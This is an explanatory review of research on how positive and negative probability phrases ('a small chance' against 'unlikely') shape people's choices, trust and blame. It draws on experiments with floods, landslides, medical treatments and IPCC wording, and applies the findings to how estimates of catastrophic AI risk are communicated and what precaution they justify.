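# How the Wording of Catastrophic AI Risk Estimates Affects Support for Precaution

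## What it means for a probability phrase to point one way

Someone who thinks that artificial intelligence has perhaps a 10 percent probability of causing a catastrophe could naturally say "it is unlikely that AI will cause a catastrophe" or "there is a small chance that AI will cause a catastrophe". Both phrases fit the estimate, but "unlikely" draws attention to the catastrophe not happening, while "a small chance" draws attention to it happening.

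A *verbal probability* is a word or phrase that expresses how probable something is, such as "likely", "possible", "doubtful" or "a small chance". Companies, expert panels and governments use these phrases when they write about risks that nobody can measure exactly. For a long time, researchers treated them mainly as imperfect substitutes for percentages. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award*, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen (2025) recalls arguing in a 1987 conference talk that these phrases also emphasise either that an event may happen or that it may not. He named this property *directionality* for want of a better term.

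The directionality of a probability phrase is whether it draws attention to the event happening or to its not happening. *Positive phrases*, such as "possible", "likely", "a chance" and "a risk", point to the event happening, while *negative phrases*, such as "unlikely", "doubtful", "uncertain" and "not certain", point to its not happening.

Whether a probability phrase is called positive or negative does not depend on whether the event it describes is welcome. In two examples from *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022), "There is a chance that you will lose" uses a positive phrase for an unwelcome event, and "I am not sure you will be successful" uses a negative phrase for a welcome one. With catastrophes, the labels therefore run against everyday usage, because the positive phrase, "There is a small chance of a catastrophe," is alarming, while the negative phrase,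 "A catastrophe is unlikely," is soothing.

### The sentence-completion test

Teigen and his colleague Wibecke Brun wanted a way to establish the direction of a phrase without trusting their own ears. In the 1990s they settled on what Teigen calls an "acid test". It works like this:

1. The researcher puts the phrase into a statement about some event and adds the word "because". For example: "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because …"
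2. Readers finish the sentence with a reason that makes sense to them.
3. The researcher sorts the reasons into those that favour the event (the area is close to the river) and those that count against it (the area is far from the river).
4. If most readers give reasons for the event, the phrase is positive. If most give reasons against it, the phrase is negative.

The test relies on something speakers of a language know without having learned it as a rule. "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because it is close to the river" sounds like a mistake, but "There is a small possibility that the area will be flooded, because it is close to the river" sounds fine, even though the probability is just as low.

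Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran a version of the test on 301 UK residents. Participants read the flood forecast containing one of four phrases, then picked the better of the two reasons about the river instead of writing their own. In a separate task, they translated a phrase into a percentage on a sliding scale.

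| Phrase | Average probability readers gave | Readers who picked the reason against a flood |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely | 18.7% | 91% |
| The likelihood is low | 17.7% | 86% |
| There is a small probability | 15.1% | 43% |
| There is a small possibility | 15.3% | 21% |

The averages in the middle column do not differ significantly, so these are *numerically equivalent phrases*, meaning that readers translate them into about the same percentage. But the reasons in the right-hand column differ sharply. In a second experiment with 481 people, readers gave "unlikely" a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility" (23.9 against 19.4 percent), yet 97 percent explained "unlikely" with the reason against a flood, compared with only 20 percent for "a small possibility".

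"A small probability" is positive on balance, but 43 percent of readers took it as negative, presumably because "small" and "probability" point in opposite directions. A phrase can also be negative without containing a negation, as in "the likelihood is low". In further experiments, Juanchich and colleagues used "the chance is small" as a negative phrase and "a small chance" as a positive one, with similar results. Moving the adjective to the end of the clause may be enough to reverse the phrase's direction.

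Other researchers have measured direction by degree instead of using a forced choice between two reasons. Juanchich and Villejoubert (2009), in *How Do Speakers Choose Uncertainty Phrases to Express Guilt Probabilities?*, asked students in Toulouse to describe a suspect's probable guilt in their own words, then rate how well a reason for guilt and a reason against it fitted the phrase they had chosen. Subtracting one rating from the other showed which way each phrase pointed and how strongly. A rough check that needs no participants is to add "very", which raises the probability conveyed by a positive phrase ("very likely" is more than "likely") and lowers the probability conveyed by a negative one ("very unlikely" is less than "unlikely").

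None of these tests used the two sentences about AI at the start of this section. Given the flood results, it is reasonable to expect those sentences to point in opposite directions, but this is an inference from other topics.

### Two forecasters and the price of oil

In Teigen's favourite demonstration, from his early work, one economic forecaster said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October, and another said it was "not quite certain" that it would.

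Teigen asked one group of people which of two forecasters, A or B, had in mind a higher probability that a price would reach $20. Two-thirds chose B, who had said it was "not quite certain", which they took to mean more than 50 percent but less than 100, perhaps 70. He told another group that the price did reach $20 and asked which forecaster had been more right. Two-thirds of this group chose A.

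This is odd numerically. If A meant 50 percent and B meant 70, B's figure was closer to the truth, because the event happened. Teigen's explanation is that A, by using a positive phrase, was "on the right track", whereas B had drawn attention to an outcome that did not occur. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, and a classroom-style demonstration like this could not settle much on its own. Later studies found similar effects, however. *Verbal probabilities* (Teigen and Brun, 2003) found that people rated positive phrases as more correct than negative ones when the event occurred, even when both phrases conveyed the same probability. *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty* (Jenkins and Harris, 2018) found that people judged a forecast less correct when its direction did not match the outcome. This effect held for both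 low and high probabilities and was larger for high ones.

If the pattern extends to AI, then after a disaster, an expert who had called it "unlikely" would look more mistaken than one who had said there was "a small chance" of it, even though both meant the same probability.

### Direction is not the same as level, vagueness or framing

People mostly use negative phrases for improbable things and positive phrases for probable ones. In *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003) asked participants how well each phrase described probabilities from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. The researchers used these ratings to predict each phrase's direction and, according to Juanchich and Villejoubert, were right in 85 percent of cases. In the Toulouse experiment, speakers expressing a 20 percent probability of guilt always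 chose negative phrases, and those expressing 80 percent always chose positive ones. These results could mean that direction is simply a by-product of the number.

A phrase's direction does not always match the probability readers assign to it. Teigen and colleagues found that readers took "a chance" to mean 41.7 percent on average and "not completely certain" to mean 52.1 percent, even though "a chance" points towards the event and "not completely certain" points away from it. In a Norwegian pre-test reported in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013), participants gave similar figures for "possible" (52.6 percent) and "not certain" (48.1 percent), which point in opposite directions.

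Such pairs exist because every uncertain event has a probability above zero and below one. A positive phrase emphasizes that the probability is above zero, and a negative phrase emphasizes that it is below one, so both can describe the same probability. A police officer can say there is a chance a suspect is guilty, and the defence lawyer can reply that it is not certain, without the two disagreeing about the number. Teigen found the same pattern when he asked a class of students about a lottery with 1,000 tickets and a single top prize of $1,000. When asked to complete "it is possible to win …", 80 percent of them wrote $1,000, and they wrote $1,000 again for "it is almost impossible to win …".

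The correlation still matters for catastrophic risks because their probabilities are usually low, and writers habitually use negative phrases for low probabilities. Some official vocabularies, such as the one climate scientists use, even prescribe "unlikely" for them. An author may therefore write "unlikely" out of habit, without meaning to reassure anyone. Switching to figures does not entirely remove direction. When Teigen and colleagues told participants that a rise in a share price was "30–40% likely", participants attended mainly to the possibility that the price might go up.

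Vagueness, meaning how wide a range of probabilities a phrase covers, is separate from direction. One reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5 percent and another 30, yet nearly all readers agree about which way it points. Teigen's summary is that verbal probabilities may be vague about probability but are not vague about direction. The effects of the two properties can still be hard to separate in an experiment. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which examines how language models interpret such phrases, reviews evidence from human readers and reports that negative wording makes numerical translations less precise, apart from any change in the average. There is some sign of this in the flood study, where readers' estimates were more spread out for "unlikely", with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, against 8 or 9 for "a small probability" and "a small possibility". When a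 positive and a negative phrase match on average but lead to different choices, the wider spread of estimates for the negative phrase could explain part of the difference.

Framing in the ordinary sense means describing the same facts by their good or bad side. In Teigen's example, a 20 percent chance of a new pandemic within ten years sounds alarming, while an 80 percent chance of no new pandemic sounds much less so. Juanchich and colleagues call this kind of framing the better-known "cousin" of directionality. In both cases, the wording changes which outcome the reader thinks about.

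A doctor who describes a 20 percent failure rate as an 80 percent success rate switches from one event to its opposite, and the number changes accordingly. Changing the direction of a probability phrase leaves the event the same. "It is unlikely that AI will cause a catastrophe" and "there is a small chance that AI will cause a catastrophe" are both about the catastrophe, and only the probability phrase differs. The failure and success rates are equivalent by arithmetic, but "unlikely" and "a small chance" are equivalent only insofar as readers translate them into similar percentages. Researchers therefore have to ask readers for those percentages before they can attribute a difference in reactions to direction.

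### Why a low probability can still justify precaution

Words like "unlikely" describe a probability but not the size of the loss. Anyone deciding about *precaution*, meaning costly action against a harm before anyone knows whether it will occur, needs both. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss.

A 50 percent chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $500 (0.5 × $1,000). A 1 percent chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000 (0.01 × $10 million). The second loss is much less likely, but it justifies up to 200 times as much spending to prevent it.

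US policymakers value one life at roughly $10 million. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, applies this figure to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head. Spread evenly over twenty years, that comes to $5,000 per person a year, and the paper arrives at about 5 percent of GDP annually. For comparison, the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

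Only a measure that removes the whole risk is worth the full $100,000. A measure that cuts the probability from 1 percent to half a percent is worth $50,000 per person. A precaution is worth taking when it costs less than the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss.

More elaborate models can give larger figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) (p(doom) is popular shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster) models a planner who weighs everyone's welfare. At a risk of about 1 percent, which the paper uses to represent the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates, the planner would still give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to eliminate that risk. In the model, this payment guarantees a good outcome. Real safety spending does not, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on spending than as a recommended amount.

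A more basic objection is that expected loss leaves out benefits. A technology that might cause a catastrophe might also cure diseases. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* accepts that a sensible decision must also count those benefits, but adds that a cost-benefit argument can show at most that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

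## Treatment and landslide experiments on choices

By that arithmetic, rewording a risk should not change whether people guard against it, as long as they infer the same probability from both wordings. Psychologists have tested this with a migraine treatment, landslide forecasts and stock tips. In most of these experiments, the wording changed what people chose or how much they trusted the forecaster.

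### Marianne's migraine

In a 1999 experiment, Teigen and Brun told participants about Marianne, a patient considering a new and controversial migraine treatment. One group read that there was "some possibility" that the treatment would help her, another read that this was "quite uncertain", and a third got a percentage instead of a phrase. Participants rated whether they would recommend the treatment on a four-point scale from "absolutely yes" to "absolutely not". Other people translated the two phrases into percentages.

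| What participants read | Probability the phrase conveyed | Would recommend the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "some possibility" | 31.7% | 90.6% |
| a figure of 30–35% | – | 58% |
| "quite uncertain" | 31.3% | 32.4% |

The results for the two phrases come from Honda, Matsuka and Ueda (2017), *Decisions based on verbal probabilities*, and the 58 percent comes from Teigen's (2022) review of the field, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. Juanchich (2024), a set of slides about that review with the same title, gives the same figures, rounded to 91, 58 and 32 percent.

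Sorting the ratings into yes and no makes the gap look a little wider than the average ratings do. The average was 1.78 after "some possibility" and 2.78 after "quite uncertain", a difference of one step on the scale, though that step separates yes from no. People who saw the percentage were divided. Compared with them, "some possibility" raised the share of recommendations by about 33 percentage points and "quite uncertain" lowered it by about 26, so neither phrase had the same effect as the number.

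One weakness is the word "uncertain". Teigen's review cites evidence that people use "certain" and "uncertain" mainly to describe someone's knowledge, and "chance" and "likely" mainly for things that vary by luck or frequency. Some participants may have taken "quite uncertain" to mean that doctors had little evidence about the treatment, which would be a reason to hesitate whatever the odds.

Honda and colleagues repeated the task with 60 Japanese undergraduates and a wider set of phrases. In their version, a friend with migraine was considering a long, costly course of acupuncture, and a knowledgeable physician described its prospects. Each student saw eight positive and eight negative phrases, one at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend the treatment. The researchers used Budescu and colleagues' rating method to find the probability that best fit each phrase.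 Some positive and negative phrases had similar probabilities, such as "it is possible" at 42 percent and "it is quite unlikely" at 43. In these cases, students recommended the treatment more strongly after the positive phrases. Because the pattern appeared across sixteen phrases, the original result is less likely to be due to a peculiarity of "quite uncertain."

### Two lexicons for the same probabilities

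People hope that a treatment will work, so a positive phrase encourages them to try it. A positive phrase about a hazard should instead encourage them to protect themselves. Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020), in *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, tested this with landslide forecasts.

The researchers started from the *probability lexicon* of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. This official table matches set phrases to ranges of percentages. Every IPCC phrase for probabilities up to 66 percent contains a negation, so the researchers wrote three sets of positive replacements, using the words "probability", "likelihood" and "chance" respectively.

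| IPCC phrase | Positive replacement ("probability" set) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| exceptionally unlikely | an exceptionally small probability | up to 1% |
| very unlikely | a very small probability | up to 10% |
| unlikely | a small probability | up to 33% |
| about as likely as not | evenly probable | 33% to 66% |

Before studying decisions, the researchers tested whether the phrases fitted reasons for or against an event. They asked 100 online workers how well forecasts about a girl called Anna passing a test fitted reasons for and against her passing. Another 100 rated landslide forecasts in the same way, with a steep slope as the reason for a landslide and vegetation holding the ground as the reason against. The IPCC phrases fitted the reasons against the event better than the replacements did. But the replacements for the three lowest ranges still fitted reasons against the event better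 than reasons for it. For the lowest range, 0 to 1 percent, the Anna experiment found no reliable difference between the two sets of phrases. Readers of "an exceptionally small probability" may focus so much on "small" that the noun hardly matters.

The researchers then asked 196 Americans and 198 British students to translate the phrases into percentages. The forecasts came from climate reports, such as one about the near-complete loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and readers could click a button to see the official ranges. The lexicons produced similar estimates, except that the British students gave higher estimates for the positive phrases for the 33–66 percent range. Many estimates fell outside the official ranges whichever lexicon people saw. In the British sample, only 31 percent of estimates for "exceptionally unlikely" and 35 percent for its replacement fell between 0 and 1 percent.

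### The evacuation game

For the main experiment, 55 people aged 18 to 31 from a university's pool of volunteers played a landslide expert. They read a forecast, decided whether to evacuate the area, and then learned whether a landslide had happened. Each person made 48 decisions, six for each of eight forecasts (four probability levels in two lexicons), in a mixed order. The points were:

| | Landslide | No landslide |
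|---|---|---|
| Evacuate | +20 | −5 |
| Stay | −50 | 0 |

A computer decided each outcome, using the top of each IPCC range as the true probability: 1, 10, 33 or 66 percent. Evacuating gives a better average score than staying when the probability is above about 7 percent, so a player who cared only about points would evacuate at every level except 1 percent. At 10 percent, evacuating loses 2.5 points on average and staying loses 5.

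The two lexicons again conveyed similar probabilities, but participants evacuated more often at every level when the forecast used the positive lexicon.

| | IPCC lexicon | Positive lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed, and a landslide came | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated, and no landslide came | 17% | 31% |
| All wrong decisions | 28% | 37% |

Participants made more wrong decisions with the positive lexicon but still earned more points. Staying through a landslide left them 70 points worse off than evacuating (−50 instead of +20), while a needless evacuation lost them only 5. For every 100 decisions, the positive lexicon prevented about 5 missed landslides and added about 14 false alarms. At those rates, it is the better lexicon whenever a missed landslide is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, and in the game it was 14 times as bad.

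The extra points came from the 33 and 66 percent levels. At 1 and 10 percent, participants earned about the same with either lexicon. At 1 percent, the positive lexicon made them evacuate more often, although staying was the better choice and no landslide occurred at that level. With a true probability of 1 percent, evacuating is the better choice only if a missed landslide is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a condition that many catastrophes would meet but this game did not.

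The authors conclude that organisations that believe action on climate change is necessary should use the positive lexicon for climate hazards. For AI, the study is good evidence that wording can change how much precaution people take against a stated hazard, but weaker evidence about how much wording matters when the probability is very low. The participants were few and young, and they were playing for points. Each saw both lexicons and got feedback after every decision, whereas policymakers facing a possible AI catastrophe would have no practice rounds. The effect of wording persisted despite the feedback, shrinking in the middle rounds and growing again by the end.

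### Trust, blame and usefulness

After the game, participants imagined that a community had relied on each forecast and stayed, and that a landslide had then caused many casualties. When the forecast had used the IPCC lexicon, they blamed the forecaster more and were less willing to trust the forecaster next time. With either lexicon, participants put less blame on forecasters who had stated higher probabilities.

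The researchers asked about trust and blame only for this kind of mistake. They did not ask how participants would feel about a forecaster whose warnings had led to needless evacuations, though the positive lexicon produced nearly twice as many needless evacuations. The result supports only the conclusion that, after a disaster that a community failed to prepare for, people more readily forgive a forecaster who said "a small probability" than one who said "unlikely". The paper's title implies a broader conclusion.

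Participants also rated how useful, informative and accurate the forecasts had been during the game. They rated the IPCC lexicon higher for the three lowest ranges and the positive lexicon higher for the 33–66 percent range. Juanchich and colleagues had predicted the opposite for the three lowest ranges. The difference between the lexicons was no longer significant once the researchers took the number of correct decisions into account. Participants may have judged usefulness by how often they had been right, since the IPCC phrases encouraged staying and most of the unlikely landslides never came, but the researchers tested this explanation statistically and could not confirm it.

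When a disaster is rare, the phrase that helps people avoid the most damaging mistake may therefore seem less useful to them in all the years when nothing happens.

### Attention to one outcome

The simplest explanation for these results is that people choose with the outcome the phrase points to in mind, which is the landslide after "a small probability" and no landslide after "unlikely". Honda (2006), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions and Its Effects on Decision Making*, studied the reasons people gave for their choices and found that the possibility of the event not happening was more prominent in those reasons after negative phrases.

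Attention can also explain why Marianne's percentage fell between the two phrases. Teigen's review describes an experiment in which people completed sentences about a team's percentage chance of success. When the chance was 30 percent, they gave reasons for success about as often as reasons against it, so the figure didn't firmly direct their attention either way. When the outcome was undesirable, most people gave reasons why it would happen, even at percentages below 30. If that holds for AI, "a 10 percent risk of catastrophe" may affect readers more like "a small chance" than like "unlikely", but none of these studies tested such a sentence.

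These experiments do not directly link attention to choice. In the landslide study, one group matched the phrases to reasons and another played the evacuation game. The two results are consistent, but they do not show that players evacuated because they were thinking about the landslide.

### Implied recommendation

Another possibility is that people infer advice from a probability phrase even when none was given, which is called an *implied recommendation*. On this account, a doctor who calls a treatment "quite uncertain" seems to be advising Marianne against it.

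Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested this idea in two experiments with 258 and 601 North American adults. Some participants read a financial adviser's forecast that a company's stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" of doing so (25% in the second experiment). Others read "likely" or a figure of 70% or 75%. The adviser never said whether to buy. Participants then read that they had acted on the forecast, buying after a high probability and staying out after a low one, and that the stock had gone up or down. They rated the adviser's accuracy, the credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future, and the researchers combined these ratings into a credibility score.

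People often say they prefer to receive numbers, and earlier experiments had found that forecasters kept more credibility after a mistake if they had used one. In this experiment, giving a percentage helped the adviser only when the forecast was low and the stock rose. "Unlikely" then damaged the adviser's credibility more than "a 20% chance" did, but it earned the adviser more credit if the stock fell. A simple preference for numbers would have favored the percentage in both cases. With high forecasts, the format made no difference, presumably because "likely" and "a 70% chance" both suggest that the stock will rise. The second experiment found the same pattern.

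Participants in that experiment also rated how clearly the forecast communicated a probability and a recommendation. They found numbers clearer about the probability and, when the probability was low, words clearer about the recommendation. (One sentence in the results section reverses this last comparison, but the abstract and discussion agree on it.) The adviser's credibility depended heavily on whether the advice participants had inferred turned out well. Once the researchers accounted for this, the forecast's numerical accuracy had almost no relationship with credibility. This is a correlation between ratings from the same people, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that people were judging the adviser on advice the adviser had never given.

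This account explains the blame in the landslide study better than attention does. A forecaster who calls a landslide "unlikely" has in effect told the community to stay and shares the blame when people die, while one who gives "a small probability" has at least mentioned the danger.

The experiments have a flaw that limits what they can show about equivalent wordings. Participants who read "unlikely" in the second experiment translated it as 48 percent on average, nearly twice the 25 percent it was supposed to match. The estimates also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Collins and Mandel could not explain this. Some participants may have given the probability that the stock would not rise. The high average does count against one rival explanation, that people punished "unlikely" because they took it to mean well below 25 percent.

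In those two experiments, participants did not make the investment decision themselves. Collins and other colleagues later ran four experiments, with 201, 439, 435 and 696 participants, on people's own inferences and decisions after an expert's financial forecast. When the probability was low, people interpreted the words more pessimistically than the equivalent numbers. They inferred recommendations that matched the direction of the forecast, and these inferences statistically accounted for how their decisions were affected by whether the forecast used words or numbers.

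These experiments compare "unlikely" with a number. Collins and Mandel did not include a low but positive phrase such as "a small chance", but they suggested that it might work more like "about a 25% chance" than like "unlikely". That would fit Marianne's case only loosely, because the percentage there led to far fewer recommendations than "some possibility" did.

### Information leakage

People may also treat a phrase as evidence about what the speaker knows. *Information leakage* is what a speaker's choice between equivalent wordings reveals about what the speaker expects or believes. For example, a glass at its halfway mark can be called "half full" or "half empty". Speakers call it "half full" more often if it started empty than if someone has just drunk from it, so listeners can infer from the description how the glass started.

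Verbal probabilities work in a similar way. Honda and colleagues report an experiment in which Honda and Yamagishi asked people to convey a 50 percent probability in words. Speakers who had expected less than 50 percent tended to choose positive phrases, and those who had expected more tended to choose negative ones. Listeners inferred the speaker's earlier expectation from the phrase in the same way. In another experiment, described in Teigen's review, speakers whose estimate had risen from 30 to 60 percent typically called the event "probable", while those whose estimate had fallen from 90 to 60 percent typically called it "not certain".

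In Marianne's case, the probability is about 31 percent with either phrase. "Some possibility" makes it good news by suggesting that the doctor expected worse, while "quite uncertain" makes it disappointing by suggesting that the doctor expected better.

Honda and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model. They assume that people judge a probability by comparing it with examples from memory. Its value is its rank among the examples:

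value = (rank − 1) / (number of items − 1)

Suppose the probability is 40 percent. If the examples that come to mind are 10, 20, 30, 30 and 50 percent, then 40 is higher than four of the five, so its value is 4/5, or 0.8. If the examples are 20, 30, 70, 80 and 90 percent, it is higher than two of the five, so its value is 2/5, or 0.4. The hypothesis is that positive phrases bring low examples to mind and negative phrases bring high ones.

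The researchers fitted the model separately to each student's recommendations, and it fitted reasonably well for 45 of the 60. Low comparison examples explained the choices after positive phrases, and high ones explained the choices after negative phrases. But the researchers inferred these examples from the same choices and did not ask students what success rate they had expected. The fit shows that leakage could produce the pattern, but the separate experiments on speakers and listeners are better evidence that it actually happens.

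Leakage also predicts that readers of a hazard forecast will be more cautious after a positive phrase, since "there is a small probability of a landslide" suggests that the danger is greater than the forecaster used to think. The attention and implied-recommendation explanations predict the same thing, so neither the evacuation game nor Marianne's case can tell the three apart. They may well operate together, since a forecaster who thinks a risk has grown has reason to draw attention to it and to recommend doing something about it.

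### Whether following the wording is a mistake

Honda and colleagues argue that it is not irrational to evacuate after one phrase and stay after the other, even if both mean the same probability, because the speaker's choice of phrase is itself information. *The rational side of decision bias based on verbal probabilities* (Gu, Honda and colleagues, 2020) explored this with computer simulations in which speakers tended to choose positive or negative phrases according to the context. Some simulated decision makers took more risks after positive phrases and fewer after negative ones, while others ignored whether the phrase was positive or negative. The first group made more rational decisions, meaning decisions that gave them more of what they valued, even when the speakers misjudged probabilities and the listeners misread vague phrases.

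The result depends on the assumption about how speakers choose phrases. If they chose at random or by rule, a phrase's direction would carry no information, and following it would be a mistake. In the evacuation game, the researchers decided which lexicon each forecast used, and a landslide was exactly as probable after "unlikely" as after "a small probability". Players who evacuated more after the positive phrase were therefore responding to an uninformative cue, though doing so happened to earn them points.

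Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, ran a lottery experiment with no adviser. They recruited 200 people in the UK to draw tickets that could win 200 pence. Half of the participants read the chance of winning in IPCC phrases, and half read it as a percentage (1, 25, 50, 75 or 99). Participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. If a random offer was higher, they sold the ticket at the offered price; otherwise they kept it and played. This rule gives participants an incentive to name the price they really think the ticket is worth.

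Bodenberger and Thommes found that people who read words set lower prices than people who read numbers for medium and high chances of winning, even when they translated the phrases as intended. If direction had driven the prices, the gap should have been clearest at 25 percent, where "unlikely" points firmly away from winning, and there should have been little difference between "likely" and 75 percent. They attribute the lower prices to *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, because even someone who reads "likely" as 75 percent cannot be sure that this is what it means.

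This could fit with the earlier experiments if direction matters most when somebody seems to be speaking. The stock adviser and Marianne's doctor had presumably chosen their words, whereas the lottery phrases were labels on an urn. That favours implied recommendation and leakage over attention, which should work just as well on a label. The evacuation game fits this explanation less well because its phrases also came from a fixed set, but players saw them as forecasts of a disaster and may have imagined a forecaster choosing them.

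The same question arises with any expert report that follows a probability lexicon. When authors can choose between "unlikely" and "a small chance", readers can reasonably take the choice as a hint about what the authors think. But if the lexicon prescribes "unlikely" for any probability up to 33 percent, readers who do not know this may wrongly take the word as a hint and act on it.

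## The climate panel's word "unlikely"

The IPCC's lexicon, the source of the negative phrases in the evacuation game, is a rule of this kind. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, give it in full:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
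| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few in-between phrases, such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5 percent.

The ranges overlap, so an event with a probability of half a percent fits all three of the lowest phrases. "Unlikely" alone covers everything from almost impossible to one in three. If the loss is the same, a 33 percent chance justifies 33 times as much spending on prevention as a 1 percent chance. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that authors give a range of percentages instead of the phrases when they have enough information.

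The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. A low-confidence finding may still describe something quite probable.

### Why the low phrases are negative

Almost every phrase in the lexicon is built from the adjective "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues reason that if an outcome is "likely", with a probability of at least 66 percent, then all the alternatives must be "unlikely", with a probability of at most 33 percent. The phrases for low probabilities are the opposites of those for high ones, and in English the opposite of "likely" contains a negation. The guidance does not discuss which outcome each phrase draws attention to.

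The climate panel's guidance notes that people interpret a 10 percent chance of dying more negatively than a 90 percent chance of surviving, and it suggests reporting both. It also stresses that low-probability outcomes can have serious effects, particularly when the damage is large, lasting or irreversible. Yet the panel's lexicon prescribes negative phrases, such as "unlikely", for low-probability outcomes. So do the lexicons of other organisations, including NATO, the European Food Safety Authority and the US Financial Accounting Standards Board.

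Whether a negative phrase plays down a danger depends on the event it describes. In their paper on landslides, Juanchich and colleagues give the example "It is unlikely that the global mean sea level will stop rising", which draws attention to continued sea level rise. But most uncertain statements in IPCC reports are about changes that might happen, so the researchers expect the negative phrases mostly to steer attention away from climate change.

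IPCC authors rarely write "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues counted 99 uses of it in the panel's 2021 report on climate physics, against 2,593 of "likely". That report also introduced the term "low likelihood", which appears 115 times. The IPCC applies it to values outside a "very likely" range. For example, it judges that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause 2 to 5 °C of warming in the long run, so it calls anything above 5 °C a low-likelihood outcome.

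### Scientists at a round table

The sentence-completion results for floods came from the first two of eight experiments in the 2025 paper by Juanchich and colleagues. They mainly wanted to know whether negative phrases make readers think that scientists disagree. They registered their plans before collecting data. They report 4,150 participants in total, but the samples they list for the eight experiments add up to 4,009.

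They had reason to expect an effect. As in the leakage experiments, speakers tend to choose a negative phrase such as "unlikely" when an earlier estimate was higher than their own. If someone else made that earlier estimate, "unlikely" contradicts it.

In the first experiment, participants imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist used a probability phrase, such as "It is unlikely that …", about the temperature rising by 3 °C by 2100. Participants said whether this scientist probably agreed or disagreed with the others, or that it was impossible to tell. In another task, they looked at an IPCC graph of projected sea-level rise and picked a value to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise by … metres". The second experiment repeated both tasks with two of the phrases and a simpler graph.

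| Phrase | Scientist agrees | Scientist disagrees | Picked a value outside the projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1* | | | |
| It is unlikely | 15% | 53% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 28% | 35% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 34% | 22% | 23% |
| *Experiment 2* | | | |
| It is unlikely | 22% | 48% | 60% |
| There is a small possibility | 47% | 22% | 11% |

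The flood results showed that readers take these phrases to mean roughly the same probability, so differences in perceived probability are a poor explanation for gaps this wide.

The graph in the second experiment showed sea level projections from 200 climate models, ranging from 50 to 90 cm with a peak at 70. When asked for an "unlikely" rise, most participants picked a value that no model had produced, even though a few models had produced 50 or 90 cm. They had not misread the graph, since 86 percent of participants correctly answered three questions about it. Among those who did, 61 percent chose a value outside the models' range for "unlikely", compared with 8 percent for "a small possibility". Of the people who picked a value outside the range, 46 percent thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 30 percent of those who picked a value within it.

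Readers seem to take "unlikely" to mean an outcome beyond what the evidence supports, and "a small possibility" to mean one at the edge of what it supports. If they interpret statements about AI the same way, they might take "a catastrophe is unlikely" to mean that no serious analysis includes a catastrophe. No experiment has tested this.

### Small chances and low probabilities

In a third experiment, reported in the supplement, Juanchich and colleagues gave 298 people the same four phrases and found much the same pattern. In a fourth, 343 people read pairs of phrases that differed only in the position of the adjective.

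| Phrase | Scientist disagrees | Picked a value outside the projections |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small chance | 22% | 19% |
| The chance is small | 37% | 40% |
| There is a low probability | 38% | 47% |
| The probability is low | 42% | 41% |

Moving "small" to the end made people more likely to pick an extreme value. It also seemed to raise perceived disagreement, but the difference was not statistically significant. Moving "low" had little effect on perceived disagreement, and people picked slightly more extreme values when it came first, as in "a low probability". Readers treated both phrases with "low" much as they treated "the chance is small".

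Readers' reactions to a phrase therefore depend on more than word order. "Low" may be a more negative word than "small", regardless of its position. If so, one of the paper's own examples, "a low probability of severe drought", conflicts with its advice to prefer positive phrases. The experiment did not include the sentence-completion test, so it is unclear whether "a low probability" is negative in the strict sense.

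### How many scientists would agree?

In their next experiment, Juanchich and colleagues replaced the round table, which encourages people to imagine an argument, with newspaper headlines containing the phrases. One headline was about Australia being 2 degrees warmer by 2050, and the other about rainfall in Africa falling by 20 percent in the next decade. The researchers asked 414 people how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree with the statement in the headline, and how far it was based on objective evidence.

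Readers thought many more scientists would agree with the Australian headline when it used "a small possibility" instead of "unlikely". The gap was 1.17 standard deviations, which is very large for a change of a few words, but only 0.21 for the African headline. Readers also thought the Australian forecast had better evidence behind it when the phrase was positive, but the phrasing made no reliable difference for the African one. The researchers suggest that a fall in rainfall may sound more disputable than a rise in temperature.

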